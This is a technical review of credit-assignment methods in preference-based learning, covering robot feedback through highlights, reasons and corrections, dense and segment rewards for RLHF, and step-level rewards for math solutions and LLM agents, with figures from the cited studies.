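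Some questions can take more time than others. Watching two one-minute runs takes two minutes and yields at most 1 bit, whereas replaying a five-second fragment yields 0.53 bits in the example. In *Multi-Level Active Prediction of Useful Image Annotations for Recognition*, Vijayanarasimhan and Grauman let a multiple-instance learner choose how detailed an annotation to request by weighing the expected reduction in uncertainty against the annotation effort. A robot could use the same approach to decide whether to ask about a run or a fragment.

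People also want to see that their answers make a difference. Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving through Interaction*, found that choosing questions by information gain makes this difference hard to see. This method selects runs that the learner currently rates as equal, and under the paper's model these runs score close to zero once the learner knows the person's preferences well. The robot therefore keeps showing mediocre behaviour even as its estimates improve.

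An alternative, CMA-ES-IG, builds on an evolution strategy called CMA-ES, which draws candidate behaviours from a probability distribution and shifts the distribution towards the ones the person ranks highest. The candidates improve over time but tend to look alike. CMA-ES-IG therefore draws many candidates, sorts them into a few clusters and shows the person the centre of each.

In simulations with 100 users and 30 rankings each, CMA-ES-IG always showed better behaviours on average than either parent method, but its estimates of users' preferences weren't always more accurate. Dennler and colleagues scored how well the estimates matched the true preferences, with 1 as a perfect match. With four features, pure information gain scored 0.93 and CMA-ES-IG 0.88. With 32 features, information gain fell to 0.37 and CMA-ES-IG to 0.52. Information gain also took about six seconds to produce each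 question with 32 features, compared with five milliseconds for CMA-ES-IG.

In a study, 14 people taught a robot arm to hand over objects and a small social robot to express emotions, ranking three behaviours at a time. They rated each method from 0 to 8:

| Method | Robot seemed to adapt | Easy to use |
|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES-IG | 5.2 | 5.5 |
| CMA-ES | 4.7 | 4.9 |
| Information gain | 4.5 | 5.1 |

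People liked CMA-ES-IG best overall. It did not differ significantly from information gain in ease of use, so its main advantage over that method was visible progress. A learner that asked about one suspected fault after another could discourage people in the same way, and showing them an improved run now and then would probably help.

### Which methods choose fragments

Most of these methods don't choose fragments in the sense needed for credit assignment:

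| Method | What the learner chooses |
|---|---|
| Settles and colleagues | one item from a bag with a known label |
| Information gain, and the other rules in the APReL library | whole runs to compare |
| CMA-ES-IG | a set of whole behaviours to rank |
| PB² | clips from different agents |
| *SENIOR* and *CLARIFY* | pairs of clips that are easy to tell apart |

Only Settles and colleagues' learner starts from a label for the whole and searches its parts for the cause. PB², *SENIOR* and *CLARIFY* use short clips as separate questions, not to explain an earlier answer about a longer run. Combining the two approaches seems feasible. Multiple-instance ranking could identify candidate fragments, and information gain could determine which one to ask about. The learner would also need a reliable estimate of its own uncertainty, which MIRank's fitted weights v don't provide because they aren't probabilities.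 In the earlier example, the algorithm put all the weight on one fragment after a single comparison.

### Asking about settled sub-behaviours

People rarely comment on what a robot already does well, so the learner may have to ask about it. But a learner that chooses questions by information gain has little reason to. If it is 95% sure that the person still values careful walking, and she answers wrongly 10% of the time, asking her about it yields about 0.12 bits. A question about a new fault can yield 0.53 bits, so the learner will keep asking about new faults as long as there are any.

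That is reasonable if the 95% is accurate. A common way to estimate uncertainty is to train several neural reward models and check whether they agree, but Driss and colleagues' experiments suggest that this works poorly. The models may all agree about walking because none of them has been trained on a recent answer that depended on it. One remedy is to let the learner's confidence decay over time. Once it falls to 80%, the same question yields 0.36 bits and is more likely to be chosen. The earlier idea of reserving one question in 20 for old skills is simpler and doesn't depend on the learner's estimates.

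*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) studied a robot arm that learns from demonstrations and then asks about whatever they taught badly. For example, someone showing the arm how to carry coffee may keep it away from a laptop but forget to keep it away from people. The arm keeps what it learned about the laptop, discards what it learned about people, and uses information gain to choose pairs of runs that differ in their distance from people. In simulations, the learned behaviour after five questions was 13% better than with standard active learning.

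The robot can also tell the person what to focus on. In a study with 12 people, both the choice of questions and these explanations significantly improved what the robot learned from ten answers per task. But in simulations where only one feature had been taught badly by the demonstrations, the benefit of explanations peaked after a few questions and then declined. If someone judges two runs only by how far the robot stays from people, the robot can't learn from her answer how to balance that against staying away from the laptop. One participant liked balancing the features, and another wasn't sure how much priority to give the feature the robot had mentioned.

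The same would happen with fragments. If the learner asks only about grasps, it can find out which grasp is better but not how much careful walking the person would give up for it. To check whether walking still matters, it could show her a careful walk followed by a clumsy grasp, and a careless walk followed by a clean grasp. If she chooses the first, the difference between the walks matters more to her than the difference between the grasps. Asking "do you still want me to walk carefully?" is easier, but almost anyone would say yes, and the answer wouldn't show how much it matters.

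A robot that always walks carefully can only show a careless walk from old recordings or a simulator. *CRED* suggests another way, since its learner chooses the environment as well as the two runs. The same path can have different consequences if the terrain changes. For example, two walks that looked equally good may no longer do so if the learner places a glass on the kitchen floor in a simulator.

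The learner shouldn't abandon a skill because of one surprising answer. If it is 95% sure that careful walking matters, and the person's answers are wrong 10% of the time, one answer to the contrary should lower its confidence to 68%, and a second should lower it to 19%. At 68%, another question about walking yields about 0.47 bits of information, so the learner now has good reason to ask again before it changes how the robot walks.

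## Letting the person point to the part

If the person points to the faulty fragment, the learner doesn't have to work out which fragment to ask about. In the earlier example of a run with five sub-behaviours, one of them at fault, a mark on the faulty one gives up to 2.3 bits, while "better" or "worse" gives at most one. The actual amount depends on how often the mark is right. If people pick one of the other four at random 10% of the time, a mark gives 1.65 bits. At 30% it gives 0.84, and at 50% only 0.32, which is less than the 0.53 bits from a good yes-or-no question that people answer correctly 90% of the time.

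### Highlights drawn on a run

The most literal way to point to part of a run is to mark it in the recording. Holk (2025), in *Improving Sample-efficiency of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, objects that learners treat every part of a preferred run as preferred. In POLITE, a system that Simon Holk built with Daniel Marta and Iolanda Leite, the person therefore chooses between two runs and then highlights which parts were good and which were bad.

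The reward model gets a second task alongside predicting preferences. The same researchers wrote out a loss of this kind in a follow-up system, described by Holk, Marta and Leite (2024), in *PREDILECT*:

loss = preference loss − α₊ × (rewards in good highlights) + α₋ × (rewards in bad highlights)

The numbers α₊ and α₋ set how much highlights count. The last step of a highlight counts in full, and earlier steps count progressively less. The stated aim is to raise rewards in good highlights and lower them in bad ones, but the printed formula has both signs reversed.

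A preference gives every step an equal push, and a highlight adds to that push rather than replacing it. Suppose the kitchen robot's losing run gets a push of −0.5 on every step, and a highlight marked "bad" adds −1 to the last step of the fumble. That step gets −1.5, while each step of the smooth walk still gets −0.5.

In *Tell me why* (Karalus, 2024), the person marks the time steps that mattered in either run, and the preferences alone determine whether those steps were good or bad. The learner measures how strongly the reward model's output responds to small changes in each step, and an extra loss term penalizes the model when the steps it responds to aren't the marked ones. Another term keeps the number of steps the model responds to small, because people's explanations usually mention only a few things.

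The test used a program instead of people to supply 700 comparisons, with marks, for each of three simulated robots. The marks clearly sped up learning for only one robot, and in the long run agents trained with and without marks earned the same reward. Any benefit is therefore that agents need fewer comparisons early on.

### Reasons in words

PREDILECT lets people type a reason instead of marking the recording. GPT-4, a language model, receives the reason and a list of features, such as speed and distance to humans. For each feature the person mentioned, it outputs whether they were pleased and whether the value was high or low. A program then highlights the stretch of the preferred clip where that feature was highest or lowest.

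So the person says what mattered, but a program decides which part of the clip shows it. This can go wrong even when GPT-4 interprets the comment correctly. One participant wrote "Did not hit a human", which GPT-4 translated as approval of a large distance to humans. The program then looks for the stretch where the robot was farthest from everyone, which may be an empty piece of corridor. The participant was more likely thinking of the moment when the robot passed close to someone and avoided them. The program also searches only the preferred clip, so it can't highlight a dropped cup in the other one.

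Holk and colleagues tested the system with 40 participants recruited online. Each compared 20 pairs of clips showing a simulated robot moving between three humans towards a star. Half of the participants could also explain their choices, and did so 61% of the time when they had a preference. The robot trained on explained preferences reached a reward of just above 0.8, compared with about 0.6 for the robot trained without explanations.

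In separate tests with a simulated person who erred 10% of the time, the agent learned faster from 200 explained answers than from 400 plain ones. The preferences were still essential, since on a simulated running task the agent scored 2,378 with 200 explained answers but only 635 when the learner used the highlights alone.

Halving the number of answers doesn't necessarily save time. The sessions lasted about 25 minutes, but the paper gives no separate times for the two groups. Suppose typing a reason takes 15 seconds and reasons always halve the number of comparisons needed. With very short clips, a comparison might take four seconds, as it did for Christiano and colleagues' contractors. Then 200 explained answers take 63 minutes and 400 plain ones take 27. If each comparison also requires watching two 30-second clips, the explained answers take about 4.4 hours and the plain ones 7.1. Reasons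 are more likely to save time when runs are long, because watching then takes most of the time.

### Naming the feature

Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, asked people which of two simulated drives they preferred and which feature was most responsible. The seven features included speed and distance to other cars. The learner assumes that people tend to name the feature that contributed most to the difference:

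P(person names f) is proportional to exp(β × θ_f × |difference in f|)

Here θ_f is the feature's weight in the person's utility function, and β measures how reliably she picks the right feature. If β is 0, she picks at random. The learner multiplies the probability of her pick by the probability of her preference and updates its beliefs about all the weights.

Ten students answered 20 questions that included the feature question and 20 that didn't. The learner fitted a separate reward function to each set, and the students then compared the resulting drives in ten new situations. They chose the drive learned with the feature question 74% of the time. Most found the feature questions useful and said they would accept the extra work. The study controlled for the number of questions but not for time, so the gain per minute is again unknown.

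Asking people for a reason may also make their preferences more reliable. From a pilot study with a few people, Basu and colleagues estimated that when two drives differ by 0.5 in utility, people choose the better one 69% of the time without feature questions and 94% of the time with them. Participants thought the questions helped them compare. However, the learner also selected different pairs when feature questions were included, favoring drives that differed in only a few ways, and these may have been easier to judge. Showing people the same pairs with and without the feature question would separate the two explanations.

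Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, also use what people leave out. They studied choices between single items, such as mushrooms to pick, so timing wasn't a factor. If a person prefers one mushroom and mentions only its colour, the learner infers that the other features didn't matter. It then swaps those features between the two mushrooms and adds the resulting pairs to its data with the same preference. If there are seven features and the person mentions two, the other five can be swapped in 31 ways, so one answer becomes 32 training examples. In their user study, these richer questions didn't significantly increase people's effort.

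This inference is risky for a robot's settled skills. If both runs contain exactly the same walk, swapping it changes nothing. But suppose the preferred run had a slightly less careful walk, and the person mentioned only the grasp. The learner would then infer from the swapped data that careful walking doesn't matter. If it scores runs with a weighted sum of features, it would apply that conclusion not only to differences too small to mention but also to ones the person would certainly notice.

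### Changing the run instead of marking it

A person can also show how a part should have gone. *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (Jain, Sharma and colleagues, 2016) lets users correct a single waypoint, one of the positions that a robot's arm passes through. In one example, the robot plans to carry a knife too close to some flowers. The user shifts the waypoint away from the flowers by moving the arm by hand, which is possible because its motors compensate for gravity. On a robot without this feature, the user drags the waypoint on a screen.

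The learner records the correction as a preference for the new path over the old one. The waypoints the user didn't change are the same in both paths, so their contributions cancel, and the preference gives information only about the part the user changed. Cancellation is useful here, though it is a problem when the learner needs information about a settled skill.

The learner still has to infer what was wrong with that part. Suppose the user moves the knife 30 centimetres farther from the flowers and accidentally raises it 10 centimetres. A simple learning rule adds the change in each feature, in metres, to its weight, so the weight on distance rises by 0.3 and the weight on height by 0.1. The learner needs other corrections to learn that height was irrelevant.

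Jain and colleagues require only that the correction improve the path on average, and they prove that the robot's average shortfall from the best path shrinks at the same rate as for methods that need perfect demonstrations. Across 35 household and 16 grocery-checkout tasks, they report that users could train the robot in a few minutes with a few pieces of feedback. This feedback also included choosing a better path from a ranked list, which is easier when the person can recognise an improvement but doesn't know how to make one. Moving a waypoint won't fix a grip that is too loose.

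Some requests concern the style of a whole run. In *Relative Behavioral Attributes* (Guan, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2022), the user watches one run and asks for more or less of a named quality, such as step size or softness of movement. Beforehand, developers rank example clips by each quality. The learner uses these rankings to score how strongly any run shows each quality, and then learns a reward function that can aim for any combination of strengths. A request for smaller steps lowers the target for step size, and the agent tries again.

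Guan and colleagues report that about ten rounds of feedback are enough, whereas the method of Christiano and colleagues needs hundreds of preferences per task. This is plausible if each round halves the remaining range. Ten rounds, split evenly between two qualities, would narrow each range to 1/32 of its original width. The ten rounds don't include the roughly 200 labelled clips the developers need first, so one user with one task may save little. Ten users would need about 300 pieces of feedback in total, instead of hundreds each.

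A person can't use these requests to show where in a run a change is needed. The strength of a quality is a sum over the run's states, so a person who wants softer movement only while the robot holds the cup can't ask for that unless the developers have defined it as a separate quality.

### A baseline that needs no extra feedback

A search in December 2026 found no user study from 2025 or 2026 that compared asking people to mark fragments of a run with asking for their preferences between whole runs. The closest is *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, in which people chose between two paths of a simulated off-road robot and ticked reasons such as "smoothness". The reasons applied to the whole clip, and people answered 350 questions in all.

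The experiment also tested a penalty that keeps the learned rewards small and steady from one step to the next. Three raters then judged the trained robots' paths without knowing which method had produced them. The learned reward supplemented an ordinary task reward, with a weight of 0.1 or 0.2.

| Added to preferences | Success (0.1) | Raters' approval (0.1) | Success (0.2) | Raters' approval (0.2) |
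|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 33% | 65% | 23% |
| Reasons | 73% | 65% | 68% | 67% |
| Penalty | 75% | 68% | 82% | 82% |
| Both | 78% | 67% | 73% | 80% |

Approval is the rate at which raters preferred the robot's path. Reasons helped a great deal compared with preferences alone, but the penalty helped at least as much and took none of the labellers' time. With only three raters, small differences between the rows mean little. Even so, researchers who attribute an improvement to people's marks should check whether a simple penalty achieves the same improvement. Holk and colleagues compared PREDILECT only with plain preferences.

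### Whether people know what they reacted to

All these methods assume that people can identify the cause of their own reactions, but a psychology experiment gives reason to doubt this. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported that shoppers choosing between four identical pairs of stockings strongly favoured the pair on the far right, yet none mentioned its position when asked to explain their choice. Unlike the stockings, a robot's runs differ from one another, and the cause of a reaction is often obvious, as when a cup hits the floor. People are more likely to mistake the cause of a vague impression, such as a sense that the robot moved strangely.

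The robot studies don't test this directly. In the pilot study of feature questions, people's answers fitted their estimated utility functions well, but this shows only that their reasons were consistent with their preferences. Someone who believes she cares about safety may name it every time, even when she chose based on speed.

Holk and colleagues checked how well GPT-4 understood the written reasons by comparing its output with a human labeller's. It matched the labeller on 86% of features, 77% of sentiments and 80% of high-or-low judgments. These percentages would all fit a check of 35 items, so the sample may have been small. Missing a feature does little harm, because the learner still has the preference. Inventing one is worse, and 11.5% of the features GPT-4 reported were ones the person hadn't mentioned. Even if GPT-4 understood every sentence perfectly, the person could still have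 given the wrong reason.

A better test, suggested earlier for reward models, is to change one fragment and leave the rest alone. If the person blames a fumble but still rejects the run when a clean grasp replaces it, the fumble was probably not the main reason. Testing every mark would cancel out the time saved, but testing a sample would give a rough estimate of how many are right. If 35 out of 50 tested marks are right, the true rate is probably between 57% and 83%.

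Agreement between people would be weaker evidence, because two people may both mark the most noticeable moment even if something else decided their preferences. The search found no measurements of such agreement for marks on robot runs.

### Marks that come too late

People are likely to mark the moment they notice a fault, which may be well after it began. In the earlier example of a cup that slips because of a bad grip, marking the slip isn't necessarily a mistake, since ordinary reinforcement learning can trace the slip back to the grip.

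This works only if the learner can recognise the slip. If its recordings include the position of the arm but not the cup, the slip looks like ordinary carrying, and the learner will penalise ordinary carrying. The marked stretch may also contain something good. If the robot catches the cup just after it slips, and the person marks both moments as bad, the reward for the catch falls too.

Asking people to start their highlights earlier may not help much if the learner uses the PREDILECT formula, which gives earlier steps less weight. If each step has 90% of the weight of the one after it, a step 20 steps before the end of the highlight has only 12% of the last step's weight. A correction is more informative because the user can observe its effect. If the user changes the grip, runs the robot again and the cup no longer slips, the grip was almost certainly the cause.

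### Using a mark as evidence

A learner can allow for wrong marks by treating them as evidence instead of as correct labels. Suppose tests show that people mark the faulty fragment 70% of the time and the one after it 20% of the time. Previous answers have narrowed the fault to either the grasp, with a probability of 75%, or the turn that follows it, with 25%. If the person marks the turn, the learner multiplies the turn's 25% by 0.7 and the grasp's 75% by 0.2, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. The turn is now more likely to be the fault, at 54%, but the grasp is still at 46%, so the learner has good reason to ask about it.

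Basu and colleagues treat the answers to feature questions in this way. If the learner is undecided between smoothness and progress, and two runs differ equally in both, an answer of "smoothness" raises the probability of smoothness to 92% when β is 2.5, the value they used in simulations. They also simulated people who were less reliable than the learner assumed. Even when these people named features at random, the learner did about as well as with comparisons alone.

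Karalus uses label smoothing, a simpler method that sets the target slightly below 1 for marked steps and slightly above 0 for unmarked ones. This reduces the pressure on the model to fit every mark exactly. The highlight terms in PREDILECT include nothing similar. A preference pushes on the reward less as the model learns to predict the answer, but a highlight pushes equally hard however high or low the reward already is, so a wrong highlight can keep distorting the reward throughout training.

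Letting people say "I don't know" also helps. In one of Basu and colleagues' simulations, it raised the probability the learner gave to roughly correct weights from 0.6 to 0.8. But when the learner also accounted for this option in choosing its questions, the probability fell to 0.23. The researchers had expected an improvement, and suspect that their rule for choosing questions works badly with this model of the person.

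None of this protects the learner from systematic errors. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many answers, but if people always blame the most noticeable moment, the learner becomes more confident in the wrong explanation with every mark. Training people might reduce such errors. In one of the experiments in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, participants learned how the task worked, studied a detailed example and practised with feedback before they compared 50 pairs of clips. Similar practice at marking could use recordings in which researchers had planted a fault at a known time. The practice marks would also show how often people were wrong and how late they tended to be. The learner needs both measurements to weigh their later marks.

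## Long answers and agent runs by language models

The same problem arises with text from language models. A person reads two long answers and picks one, perhaps because the other got a single date wrong, but the learner receives only her choice, without the reason for it.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so an answer is a trajectory whose actions are tokens. Agents built on language models produce much longer trajectories. *Self-Credit* (2026) describes an agent that receives a query and works through a series of turns. In each turn, it writes reasoning, calls a tool such as a search engine, and reads the result. It then gives an answer, and the whole run earns a reward of 1 or 0.

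*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on credit assignment for language models and reports that agent runs typically take from 10 to more than 100 turns, often with over 100,000 tokens. If an agent makes one bad tool call in turn 3 and dozens of good ones afterwards, a single low score at the end penalizes all the calls equally.

### One score at the end

In standard RLHF, a reward model learns from people's comparisons and then scores each new answer as a whole. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024) explain in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the last token receives the whole score and every other token receives 0. Training usually adds a small penalty at each token for straying from the original model, but this penalty contains no information about which tokens people liked.

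Both credit assignment problems described earlier arise here. The reward model has to infer what people liked, and the training algorithm has to determine which tokens contributed to the score. If the reward model wrongly favours long answers, solving the second problem better may only make the language model learn to write long-winded answers sooner.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common training algorithm, uses another network to predict the reward still to come after each token. If the prediction drops sharply when the model writes a wrong date, PPO attributes the lower reward to the date. But this network also learns from one score per answer, and its early predictions may be poor.

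Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does without the extra network. It generates several answers to the same prompt and gives every token in an answer the same credit:

credit = (answer's reward − group's average reward) / (group's standard deviation)

If one of four runs succeeds, every token in that run gets +1.73 and every token in the other three gets −0.58. If all four fail, every token gets 0.

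*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the group average also becomes a poor baseline as a run progresses. Suppose an agent succeeds in 20% of its runs. In one run it reaches a point where success is 90% likely, then fails because of its last action. That action lowered the expected reward by 0.9, but the run's reward is only 0.2 below the group average.

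### Spreading the score over tokens

Chan and colleagues divide the final score among the tokens using the reward model's own attention. When the reward model computes its score, its last layer gives each token a weight α, and the weights add up to 1. If the score is r, each token receives:

reward = β × α × r

The last token also receives (1 − β) × r, where β is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the score to spread.

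For example, suppose someone asks when and where the *Titanic* sank, and the model answers "In 1912 in the Pacific". The year is right but the ocean is wrong. The reward model gives the answer −2, and β is 1. With made-up attention weights, the rewards are:

| Token | Attention | One score at the end | Even spread | Spread by attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In | 0.05 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| 1912 | 0.30 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
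| in | 0.05 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| the | 0.05 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| Pacific | 0.55 | −2 | −0.4 | −1.1 |

"Pacific" gets the most blame, as it should, but the correct year also gets more than it would if the blame were spread evenly. As with Hindsight PRIOR's targets for robots, every token's reward has the same sign as the total, which Chan and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

The error does less harm than it could, because each column still adds up to −2. Spreading the score never changes an answer's total reward, and Chan and colleagues prove that the best policy therefore stays the same. The spreading can only change how quickly and reliably the model learns.

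They tested this on three tasks and measured the average reward during training:

| Task | One score at the end | Even spread | Spread by attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Dialogue | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

In the dialogue task, spreading the reward evenly over the tokens gave 86% of the improvement, although this gives no information about which tokens mattered. So most of the benefit there came from more frequent rewards rather than better credit assignment. Attention made more difference for the film reviews, but a sentiment classifier scored those, so the result doesn't show that attention identifies what people care about.

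Spreading the score also made training more stable. Standard training failed more often as the researchers forced the model to write longer reviews, while spreading the score evenly or by attention kept working. In a separate test of the dialogue models, an automatic judge preferred the attention-trained model's answers 69% of the time. *RED* (2024), which redistributes the score over tokens in a different way, also reports consistent improvements over using a single score.

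### Scoring segments of text

A single token is often too small to judge, because it may be only part of a word and its value can depend on what comes next. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) therefore scores short segments, starting a new one wherever the next token is hard for a language model to predict. After "Sierra", for example, "Nevada" is easy to predict, so both go in the same segment.

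The reward model learns only from preferences between whole answers. It scores each segment, averages the scores over each answer, and puts the averages into the Bradley–Terry formula. Akrour and colleagues proposed a similar method for robots in 2012. Here the answers are the bags and the segments are the items, but the model averages the item scores instead of looking for the best item.

Averaging the segment scores to predict preferences causes a problem later, when the training algorithm maximizes their sum. As with robots, adding 1 to every score leaves the predicted preferences unchanged but rewards the model for writing longer answers. To correct for this, Yin and colleagues subtract from each score the typical score for a segment at that position in an answer, then divide by the typical spread. Without this correction, answers got longer and the model's win rate against a reference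 model fell from 31% to 20%.

They trained three small language models with different units of reward. These are their win rates, adjusted for answer length, with a language model as the judge:

| Unit of reward | Phi3-mini | Phi3.1-mini | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 18.9% | 14.9% | 16.3% |
| Whole answer | 27.1% | 19.4% | 21.2% |
| Token | 27.8% | 22.5% | 23.8% |
| Segment | 31.1% | 26.2% | 25.1% |

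Scoring whole sentences did slightly worse than scoring whole answers on the one model where the researchers tried it (25.6%), so smaller units don't always help. A reward model that judges complete answers well may also judge their parts badly. Using an ordinary whole-answer reward model to score segments was much worse, reducing Phi3-mini's win rate to 14.4%, below where it started.

The segment scores look sensible in the examples that Yin and colleagues show. One answer about earthquakes repeats some sentences, and the repeats get consistently low scores. But a few examples are weak evidence that the scores match people's reasons, and the win rates don't test whether they do.

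### Asking people about sentences

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, asked people to mark errors in long answers to factual questions: irrelevant or repetitive passages, false or unverifiable statements, and missing information. Because people often disagreed about exactly where an error began and ended, the researchers used the marks only to label whole sentences or parts of sentences.

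They trained a separate reward model for each type of error. The relevance model, for instance, gives +1 to each part of a sentence that it classifies as relevant and −1 to the rest. Training uses a weighted combination of the three models' rewards.

Marking one answer took about six minutes, the same as comparing four answers to one question. On 200 questions, human evaluators preferred the answer from the model trained on marks 61 times and the answer from the model trained on preferences 49 times, with ties in the rest. This difference could easily be due to chance. The model trained on marks had a clearer lead on completeness, with 39 wins to 19. The model trained on preferences gave more irrelevant or repetitive material than the original model.

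The separate rewards conflicted with each other. Without the relevance reward, answers became about 76% longer because the model copied passages from its sources. Someone has to choose the weights for separate rewards, whereas a single overall preference combines these considerations automatically.

Another of their experiments isolates the effect of reward timing. The model had to continue a text without becoming toxic, and an automatic detector trained on human labels gave the reward. One version gave a single reward at the end. The other gave a reward after each sentence, equal to the drop in toxicity since the previous sentence. These drops add up to the single reward, apart from a constant, but toxicity fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with the single reward and to 0.081 with a reward after each sentence.

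### Step labels in mathematics

Credit assignment is easier to study in mathematics, because a solution has distinct steps and a program can check the final answer. Outcome supervision gives feedback on the final answer, and process supervision gives feedback on each step.

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) made the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback, using primary-school word problems. They measured how often the final answer was wrong and, among solutions with the right answer, how often the reasoning contained a mistake. For each problem, the model wrote 96 solutions, and either a majority vote or a reward model trained on final answers chose among them.

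| Language model trained on | Chosen by | Wrong answers | Faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions | reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |

Learning from human-written steps barely improved the answers but made the reasoning much more reliable. This matters in teaching, for example, where a right answer with a wrong explanation can do harm. (The figures for faulty reasoning are rough, since human raters often disagreed.)

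Uesato and colleagues also paid people to find the first major mistake in 1,560 solutions, which gave them 9,856 step labels. A reward model trained on these labels did only slightly better than one trained on final answers, with 3.5% faulty reasoning against 4.4%. To their surprise, the final-answer model's predictions agreed more closely with the human step labels than with the final-answer labels it was trained on. It had apparently learned to recognise correct steps without being trained on step labels. They warn that this result may be specific to their dataset.

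Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected far more labels on harder problems. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, stopping at the first mistake, so the labels show where that mistake occurred.

The reward model in "Let's Verify Step by Step" estimates the probability that each step of a solution is correct and multiplies these probabilities to score the solution. Choosing the highest-scoring of many solutions written by a model based on GPT-4 gave the right answer to 78.2% of 500 test problems. On newer science and mathematics exam questions, this method got 72.9% right, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for a majority vote.

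These two reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a fairer comparison with smaller models. They used the large step-level model in place of human labellers and varied only the type of label. Step labels worked better at every amount of data. Labelling a set made up mostly of convincing wrong solutions was also about 2.6 times as efficient as labelling a random set.

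The two studies are compatible. Lightman and colleagues suggest that a few step labels may do no better than many outcome labels, while many step labels do better. They also point out that most solutions to hard problems contain an error somewhere, so learning that one is wrong adds little. But they used the reward model only to choose among finished solutions. They didn't train a language model to maximize its scores, so training didn't push the solutions towards the reward model's mistakes.

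### Inferring step rewards from final results

Human step labels are expensive, so researchers looked for ways to label steps automatically. Math-Shepherd generates several continuations from each step of a solution and labels the step by how often they reach the right answer. Labelling a ten-step solution with eight continuations per step requires generating 80 continuations.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, avoid this with a different kind of reward model. They train a language model to recognise correct solutions, but define its score as a comparison with a fixed reference model:

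score = β × log(probability under trained model / probability under reference model)

The probability of a solution is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the logarithm turns the score into a sum. Each step's reward is its part of that sum. Suppose the trained model assigns each of the first two steps of a solution twice the probability that the reference model does, and the third step one-eighth. With β at 1, their rewards are about 0.69, 0.69 and −2.08. The total is −0.69, which is negative because of the third step.

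Yuan and colleagues tested reward models by using them to choose among 4, 16 or 64 solutions from three language models. Their best version reached an average accuracy of 50.4%, against 47.8% for their reimplementation of Math-Shepherd. Another version reached 48.4% using about 1/39 of Math-Shepherd's computation. Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels did not improve the results, though Yuan and colleagues caution that the labels were noisy.

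This is good evidence that the method picks good solutions, but less direct evidence that it identifies the faulty steps. They ranked each solution by its lowest-scoring step, as in the worst-fragment rule, and checked only whether the chosen solution had the right answer.

The same formula comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), where it learns from human preferences by raising the score of the preferred answer above that of the other. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) describes how Yuan and colleagues replaced the preference pairs with labels for correct and incorrect answers. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) lists half a dozen other ways to obtain step rewards without step labels, such as having a model evaluate its own reasoning.

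### Scoring the turns of an agent

Human preferences take especially long to collect for agent runs. In one programming set-up that Zhang cites, runs averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 13 hours to read two such runs in full before stating a single preference between them. Most recent work on agents therefore uses tasks that a program can check.

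*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adapts the log-ratio formula to agents in a method called iStar. It pairs successful runs with unsuccessful ones and trains a reward model to score the successful runs higher. The reward for each turn is again a log ratio, but it compares the reward model with the agent's previous version. Training alternates between the agent and the reward model, so the reward model adjusts as the agent's behaviour changes.

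iStar then combines two kinds of credit:

credit for a turn = credit for the run + α × credit for the turn's own reward

Suppose a successful run gets +1 and one pointless click in it gets −1.4. With α at 1, the click's total is −0.4, so the agent becomes less likely to repeat it even though the run succeeded.

Liu and colleagues tested iStar on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, and on VisualSokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. These are average success rates over three training runs:

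| Method | WebShop | VisualSokoban |
|---|---|---|
| One score per run (RLOO, similar to GRPO) | 77.4% | 86.3% |
| One score per run (GRPO) | 80.1% | 85.6% |
| Implicit rewards for tokens (PRIME) | 81.5% | not tested |
| Comparing actions taken in the same state (GiGPO) | 84.1% | 85.9% |
| iStar with RLOO | 86.5% | 91.7% |

Step rewards added 9.1 percentage points on WebShop and 5.4 on VisualSokoban. iStar's lead over GiGPO on WebShop is less certain, since it is smaller than the variation between training runs. iStar also improved results in SOTOPIA, a set of simulated social situations, but GPT-4o, rather than people, graded the conversations. iStar needs only rankings of whole runs, so it could learn from human preferences, but these experiments don't show how well that would work.

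*TRACE* (2026), a newer method, scores turns using a frozen language model. It gives the model the run so far and measures the probability the model assigns to the known correct answer. If a search raises this probability from 1% to 4%, the log-probability rises by 1.39, and the search earns credit even if the agent later fails. TRACE substantially improved tool use on long search tasks, and the skill transferred to searches of the open web. But it needs a known correct answer, which a person's preference between two holiday plans doesn't provide.

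*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines credit for the whole run with credit for the individual step. It weights the two separately for each decision, according to how improbable the agent's response was. With two sizes of language model, its method achieved the highest average success rates of the methods compared on WebShop and on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. This result and TRACE's both depend on automatic feedback.

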